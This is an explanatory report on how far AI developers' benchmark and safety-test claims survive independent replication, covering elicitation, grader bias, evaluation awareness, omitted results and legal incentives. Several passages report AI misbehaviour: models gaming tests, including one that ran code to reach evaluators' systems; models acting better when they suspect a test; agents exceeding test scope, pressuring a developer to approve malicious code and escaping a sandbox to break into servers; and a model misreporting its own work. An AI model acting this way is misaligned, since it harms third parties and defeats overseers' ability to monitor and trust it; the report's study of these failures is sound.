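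Scores can differ far more on tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a model needs a scaffold, the part of the harness that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Epoch found that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Scores also depend on how testers access the model. When Epoch ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host never received the instruction that set how much reasoning gpt-oss should do, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a test of customer-service tasks between its own interface and the standard one that many outsiders use.

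Hardware can also change a score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic investigated why its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system was shutting down any program that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. With the same model and tasks, scores differed by 6 points between the strictest limits and no limits. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. It also notes that a developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which outsiders can't easily do.

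Some differences in method matter little. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gives SWE-bench scores for only the 477 of 500 tasks that OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. A developer could cheat by dropping hard tasks, but Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks itself, calculates on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that removing those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

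Many of these faults lower the outsider's score. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing should score 25%, Epoch AI recorded scores of 13% to 15% for three older models because they didn't give their answers in the required format. In February 2026 Epoch overhauled its scaffold, testing environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch's weaker set-up would have caused part of any earlier gap between a developer's score and its own. Outsiders' scores on agentic tests therefore often need to be corrected upwards.

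These causes don't require anyone to lie, but they aren't necessarily innocent. A developer that picked the best of several set-ups could truthfully attribute the gap to "different settings". Outsiders could check that explanation more easily if developers published their settings, but Reuel and colleagues found that developers do so even less often than outside evaluators.

### o3 and FrontierMath

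Several of these causes contributed to the best-known dispute over a developer's score. Epoch built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from original problems. In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model could solve about 25% of them. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's explanation that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, allowed more computing per problem, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's figure may have come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap in scores. If the later set contained all of the earlier one, a model that solved 45 of the original 180 would score at least 15.5% on the 290, even if it failed every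 new problem.

The model had changed as well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for use in products, and that customers could not get as much computing power as the preview had used. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had tested both models. The preview scored 76% on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, and 88% with the limits on computing lifted. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. The preview's scores were a poor guide to the product people could buy, even though a third party had measured them.

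OpenAI's December figures had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's later one, according to the BusinessGhana article, but the 25% got the attention. The 25% was most likely a true score for a system that no customer ever used, so it would have misled a buyer. Someone worried about what AI could do with a large budget should arguably have paid more attention to it than to the 10%.

A change of model can't fully explain the gap, because a similar one appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's claim of more than 32%, for a version that could run Python code, with the 11% that Epoch got using its own scaffold. Epoch said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

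There was also a less innocent possibility, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to all their solutions except those for a set of 50 still in preparation. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Epoch said it should have been more open.

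A company with the answers could train its model on them or tune its methods to the questions. The gap between 25% and 10% is no evidence that OpenAI did either, because Epoch's test used the same OpenAI-owned collection and differed from OpenAI's test in too many ways. A better check would be to run the same model with the same set-up on the 50 withheld problems and on the rest. A model that had benefited from the answers should do noticeably worse on the withheld problems.

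### Newer models, and scores that agree but are wrong

Epoch's GPQA comparison stops at models from 2025. Outsiders have tested many 2026 models, but usually in ways that make their scores hard to compare with the developers'. In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench ran the current generation of models through their own simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they were not reported by the labs. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), takes a similar approach, giving every model the same scaffold with only a command line. Using a uniform set-up is a fair way to rank models but a poor way to catch a developer exaggerating, because a developer's score should be higher anyway in a scaffold built for its own model.

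OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists only 43 problems in that tier, so 98% means missing about one. Epoch's harness also cuts a model off after a million tokens, whereas a developer can allow as many as it likes. A slightly lower score from Epoch would therefore mean very little. OpenAI also still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

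A developer's score and an independent run can agree and both be wrong, because they use the same test. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. For a year and a half, OpenAI and Epoch had both scored models on the faulty version, which probably made all of the models look weaker than they were.

When benchmark questions leak, a developer's score can match an independent run and still be too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions have ended up in models' training data. A model that has memorised the solutions will score too well whoever runs the test.

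## Do developers' safety tests hold up when outsiders repeat them?

When outsiders have repeated a developer's safety test, their results have sometimes differed greatly from the developer's. A careless safety test usually makes a model look safer, so developers have less reason to look for their mistakes than they do on capability benchmarks. Outsiders also have fewer chances to catch those mistakes, because many of the questions are secret and ordinary customers can't get a model without its safeguards.

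### Weak elicitation

Several of the largest gaps appear in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), AI Lab Watch's critique of the leading developers' dangerous-capability evaluations. The models it covers are long out of date, but the examples show how large an elicitation error can be.

One example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from the model nicknamed Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had already got 0.51 from the same model. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's set-up, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. The forum post *new website analyzing ai companies model evals* says Anthropic claimed to have shown that Sonnet 3.7 could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.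 Weak elicitation, meaning a set-up that doesn't bring out the model's full ability, would undermine that claim. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain the difference fully enough for a reader to tell how much of the gap comes from elicitation.

Sonnet 3.6 is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model for which Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score 10 points above Epoch AI's. Anthropic's figure was higher than the outsider's on a test where high scores help sell the model, and lower on a test where low scores are reassuring. A self-serving bias would produce this pattern, but chance would also produce it about a quarter of the time if each gap were equally likely to go either way.

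Meta's cybersecurity tests had an even larger error. When other researchers repeated some of them with better methods of eliciting the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had argued that its tests ruled out dangerous hacking ability. AI Lab Watch accepts that the model did not have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right, but the tests gave almost no support for it. Anyone who trusted the tests because their conclusion was right would have kept trusting them for stronger models.

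Google DeepMind revised its own score on its only test of AI research ability. It first reported about 0.15, with one attempt per task, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts can easily raise a score this much. If a model solves a task 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time. A single attempt measures how reliable the model is. For a dangerous capability, a score that allows several attempts is more relevant because it measures what a persistent user could get from the model, as long as the user can recognise a good answer. At the time of the critique, OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt on such tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to allow ten.

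AI Lab Watch says its elicitation examples are cherry-picked because developers had published too little for a systematic analysis. Readers should therefore discount them as they would a developer's best runs. The examples prove that large errors happened, but give little evidence of how common those errors were.

### Scores without a pass mark

Developers also rarely said in their 2025 reports what result would have worried them, a problem that better elicitation would not have fixed. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. An outsider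 could have reproduced all these results exactly and still not known whether they supported each company's conclusion.

Outsiders could seldom have repeated the tests exactly, because developers' reports leave out many of the details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares these reports with STREAM, a set of 23 criteria for what a report on a chemical or biological test should disclose. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Across all the reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one developer, so the companies could have disclosed much more by adopting one another's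 practices.

Developers now put more effort into some of these tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology problems with the model for up to 16 hours, in an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes. People can fix a badly formatted answer or ask again when a model gives up, whereas an automated test would record a failure. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model.

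No team's report in the exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring. But the teams complained of significant problems with the software and tools around the model, so even this test may have underestimated what the model can do. Mowshowitz complained about the lack of a clear pass mark, as AI Lab Watch had more than a year earlier.

Under-elicitation matters less once a developer concedes that a model has reached a threshold, because the safety case then depends on safeguards and the model's behavior, which outsiders have to test in other ways.

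### Tests by a rival and by a government

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. A rival has an incentive to find faults, which makes its praise unusually credible. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models overall, or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of whether models make up facts, while its own reasoning models refused far fewer and got more wrong. Because each company used its own tests rather than repeating the other's, the exercise shows what a rival would notice but not whether either company had exaggerated its earlier results.

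The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on AISI's work with more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. It reports that AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. A developer could still truthfully report that its model refused every request on a fixed list, because such a list tests how the model responds when people simply ask for something harmful, while AISI's experts actively looked for weaknesses.

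The effort needed to defeat safeguards is a better guide to their strength than a finding that applies to every system. AISI found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. Developers would inform readers better by reporting this effort, including who did the work and how long they spent, than by reporting a refusal rate close to 100%.

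AISI tested how Claude Mythos 5 behaves with a goal and few restraints. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code.

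Forkast reports that the seven models AISI tested took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in total. If that total includes the 43 Mythos 5 runs, the other six models together took such actions in one of 79 runs, or about 1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5. Anthropic did not dispute AISI's finding, and both organisations concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

Anthropic's search of its own records initially missed an incident in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of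 similar severity. METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

Outside testers also make mistakes. All four of those incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. AISI describes how a similar mistake made one of its own cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an external service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI also warns that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities, so a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may need to be corrected upwards even when a government ran the test.

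### Who grades the answers

Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but many safety tests produce free text or long conversations, which testers often grade with another language model. The choice of grader can change which model looks safest.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench test and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A response counted as safe if it pointed out that something was missing, asked a question or expressed suitable uncertainty, and as unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway. Afrasyab first used GPT-5.5 to grade four models, including GPT-5.5 itself, and then had all four grade the same saved answers.

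| Model tested | Unsafe answers, graded by GPT-5.5 | Unsafe answers, graded by the three other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it graded itself, but third when only the other companies' models graded it. Part of the change reflects general leniency rather than favouritism, because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient grader across all companies' answers. It rated its own answers 16 percentage points more favourably than the other graders did, and adjusting for its general leniency reduces that gap to about 10 points. With only 50 conversations, this gap is not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone.

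Across all four companies, graders tended to favour their own company's model (p = 0.04). That was the lowest p-value the test could produce, because there are only 24 ways to pair four graders with four models. Because the study used only one model per company, it also can't separate a preference for the company's model from a preference for a familiar writing style.

The study has other weaknesses. Afrasyab was its only author and paid for it through his own company. The conversations were the first 50 in the dataset, not a random sample, and a doctor could still answer 14 of the 33 automatically shortened prompts that Afrasyab checked. The result is a good reason to ask who graded a safety test, but the 16-point gap is too uncertain to use as a standard correction.

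No developer took part in this study, and an independent researcher could have published the GPT-5.5 grades as a third-party result without noticing the problem. Readers need to know whether the tester is independent and, separately, whether the grader is.

The AI graders, though from several companies, also shared a leniency that comparing them with one another could not reveal. Two independent doctors graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. One doctor rated 52% appropriate and the other 70%, while GPT-5.5 rated 84% appropriate and Claude Opus 4.8 rated 80%. All four AI graders agreed that 31 answers were appropriate, but the stricter doctor rejected about a quarter of those. The doctors also disagreed a good deal, perhaps because one thought it more important to ask for missing details before giving advice, so human grading isn't a perfect standard either.

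*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and probes the model under test, while another model, the judge, grades the conversation. The tests covered eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, with many combinations of models. The model under test had the largest effect on the score, but the auditor and the judge each had about half as large an effect. The smallest judge gave a low severity rating or a pass to 44% of the conversations that a leading model had rated as serious failures, compared with about 10% for two larger judges.

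Switching between reliable judges mostly moved all the scores up or down together, so it had little effect on comparisons between models. Switching auditors affected the comparisons too, and stronger auditors produced lower safety scores. A weak auditor therefore makes a model look safer than it is, much as weak elicitation does. When a developer reports that a new model behaves better than the last one with the same auditor and judge, that comparison deserves more trust than the absolute rate of misbehaviour.

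### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the result misleading even if the test was well run and fairly graded. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This admission should be discounted very little, because OpenAI gains nothing obvious by casting doubt on its own tests.

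AISI and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considers that it might be in a test, though at different rates. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares that figure with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

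The two organisations measured different things, so Anthropic's lower number does not mean that it played the problem down. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and counted the test conversations in which a belief about being tested seemed to affect what the model did. A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought, so Anthropic's 43% is arguably the more worrying figure.

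Neither number measures how much better the model behaved because of its suspicions, or whether it behaved better at all. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this effect, which could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of ordinary use, the real rate will be 8.2%. The developer and an outside evaluator would both report 1.4%, but their agreement would add little evidence because both results would contain the same bias.

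If the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, even a 96% rate of suspicion would not distort the results. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published guidance for Claude, but the available evidence suggests developers can't take it for granted. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Ordinary tests of those models would therefore have made them look safer than they were.

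Testers can't rule out test recognition by discarding the conversations in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%, so a tester who relied on what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that the newer one recognised tests less often.

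Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original evaluation for AISI to test whether such behaviour is largely irrelevant to ordinary use, as a developer might argue, because the model would then know that people were real. The model's reasons for believing that the people were simulated were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

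Anthropic and AISI agree about how Mythos 5 behaved, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The training explanation is more favorable to a developer. Repeating the same test can't settle the disagreement, because either cause would produce the same good scores.

Better evidence would need to come from tests that a model can't distinguish from real use, from records of real use, or from inside the model. Developers have an advantage with the last two. OpenAI, for instance, monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need similar access to models' internal workings to detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. With that access, they could also alter a model's internal activity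 during a test and see whether its behaviour changes, as testers did with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

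## Which results do developers leave out, and what makes a false claim costly?

Outsiders can repeat a test only if they know it exists. Developers choose which results to publish, so readers need some idea of what developers tend to leave out and what they stand to lose by misleading the public.

### Subjects that developers report less than they used to

The largest count of missing results concerns social impacts, not catastrophic risks. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On each,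 a report scored 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' scored 2.64. The gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper on bias was included because it tested for bias, while a release report could score 0 on every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good its tests are, so a detailed account of a bad test would still earn a 3. The outsiders' high average is therefore weak evidence that they do better work. The developers' low average is more informative, and the 186 release reports alone averaged only about 0.56.

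Changes over time help distinguish what developers can't report from what they choose not to. The average release report's score on environmental costs fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to about 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Measuring these costs had not become harder, and some developers had done it before. Newer companies that never reported them could explain part of the fall, but the researchers also found declines within companies, including Google and Anthropic. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across all developers, bias reporting fell less steadily than environmental reporting and recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025.

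Ten anonymous interviews with people at commercial and non-profit developers suggest some reasons for leaving results out. One interviewee said companies don't report their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, which one interviewee linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the interviewees had little reason to invent unflattering ones.

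Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps. Only about 8% of the release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outside researchers published almost nothing on the subject because they would have needed the companies' own records.

The study didn't cover tests of biological and similar dangers, so it can't show whether developers omit those results for the same reasons. It does show that a developer can report thoroughly on one subject and say almost nothing about another. Anthropic publishes long system cards but averaged 0.51 across the seven subjects, below OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30.

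### Missing settings and missing outsiders

A published score is hard to check if the developer doesn't explain how it ran the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. They looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the maximum output length. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers supplied 0.0%.

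The zero may be a little unfair to developers. Some of the database's results come from standard test software, which can record settings automatically, while a score copied from a company's announcement may lose a setting that the company gave elsewhere. Outsiders also did badly, and 96.5% of all results in the database lacked at least one of the basic settings. For tests of agents, where the set-up can matter most, no result included either the plan for the run or the limits on it.

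These omissions make it harder to choose the right discount. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points below Anthropic's, and Epoch could not explain the gap. Without the missing settings, readers could not tell whether it came from a difference in method or an exaggeration. A reader in that position should mostly widen the uncertainty around the developer's score.

Developers also seldom include anyone else's results. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Developers reran rival models under the same set-up as their own in only eight reports, and in 22 they copied at least some rivals' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different. Four reports stated that the developers had trained the model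 more than once or gave a spread across training runs, and all four dated from before 2024.

Two AI models read the reports for this review, and a third settled their disagreements. Software confirmed that the passages they quoted were real, but no human checked their interpretations. But the first two models agreed well on whether a report included third-party evaluation, so the count of eight is probably about right. The omission is also less serious for open-weight models, because outsiders can run their own tests after release.

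### Results with and without safeguards

A safety report can look complete while omitting half the results a reader needs. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argue that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed them or stole the model, and testing with them measures whether they work.

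They demonstrated the point on four then-current models. Because they had no access to unprotected versions, they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
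|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both columns of results to compare the models' risks. GPT-4o looks only as risky as o1 in the first column, but it complied far more often. In the second, o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to anyone who got past its refusals.

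At the time, most companies published one kind of result or neither. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic described what "low-refusal" versions of its models could do, without defining the term or testing whether the released versions' safeguards worked. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

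Recent documents from the two leading American developers are better in this respect. Anthropic reports tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without some of their safeguards, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards.

Readers still have to check that two figures were measured with the same safeguards in place. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, the earlier model went beyond its authorised target far more often, but it was running without its production safeguards. If the newer model had its safeguards on, they could account for some of the improvement, and that part would be lost if a user or thief removed them.

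### What a developer gains from a flattering report

Corporate customers are wary of a model that might embarrass them or damage their systems. Investors want to hear that a model is powerful, but also that regulators and lawsuits won't stop its sale. Release dates add to the pressure, because a bad result shortly before a launch delays the product, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. Companies that sponsor drug trials face similar pressures.

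Employees who resist may also fear for their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

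The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a cyberattack by its own AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job and the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

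The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what the researchers disclosed. That may be proper in a personnel matter, but it leaves outsiders nothing to check. The researchers had just lost their jobs and had reasons to see the decision as unjust. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while doing safety work.

The effect on OpenAI's reports depends more on what the remaining staff believe about the dismissals than on which account is accurate. If they think that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator could end their careers, they will share less, and both METR's findings and OpenAI's own will be worse. If they think instead that the three researchers mishandled secrets, the reports may not change much. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged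 open disagreement about safety.

### What a false claim can cost

A company that cared only about money would exaggerate whenever

gain from the claim > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Lawsuits by US states give a rough idea of how large the loss could be. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If a developer expected to lose that much if a false safety claim were exposed, and put the chance of exposure at 10%, the threat would outweigh any gain below $1.8 billion. At 1%, it would outweigh only gains below $180 million. Meta's case was about harm to children, not false test results, so a developer might reasonably expect a much smaller loss.

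OpenAI now faces suits that do concern its safety claims. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it under their state's consumer protection laws. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking the chatbot undergoes adequate safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all of the incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections.

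These are allegations so far, and "adequate" testing is a vague standard. Whoever wins, the suits could still make useful evidence public, such as internal test results, because each side in a US lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other.

California's suit, which the state's Attorney General announced on 15 November in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), deals more directly with what a developer said about its own controls. It centres on the cyberattack that METR investigated, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments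 under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. The disclosure deserves only limited credit as an admission against interest, because the victim already knew about the attack and could have announced it first.

The suit also describes incidents that may be missing from the public record. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. In October, OpenAI said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. California says OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information and one that gained administrator-level access to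 OpenAI's own systems. The two sides may disagree about what counts as similar, or OpenAI may have learned of some incidents after October. Readers can't tell without a list of the incidents. The state has an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but a court can check whether the company made the admission.

The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. California also has a law specifically aimed at AI safety claims, SB 53, enacted in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.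 Even if a company were certain to be caught, one penalty would deter it only from lies worth less than $1 million, so the law's disclosure requirements probably matter more than its fines.

False claims can cost a company more under securities law, because investors can sue over misleading statements that affected the value of their shares. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-offering document can be misleading if the company omits facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume about the basis for that opinion. A "low" risk rating is this kind of opinion. If a company put one in an offering document while withholding serious contrary evidence, investors who learned of the evidence could have a case.

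Often only an employee could tell outsiders that a developer's safety claim is false or leaves out results. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who take a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

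Most of these legal risks deter false statements but do little to deter silence. California's case relies partly on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and the state would have had less to use against a company that had offered none. Developers may therefore respond to lawsuits by claiming less, as they seem to have done about their environmental impact. In their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. This would make candour less risky, but a careless company could also claim the protection, so requiring companies to publish specified results seems a more reliable way to prevent omissions.

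### When a company acts on a bad result

Developers sometimes act on unfavourable results. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

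This is better evidence than an admission in a system card, because OpenAI gave up a planned product rather than describing a flaw in one it went on to sell. It shows that a model can fail the company's alignment tests and that a failure can stop a launch, which makes it less likely that the tests are a formality.

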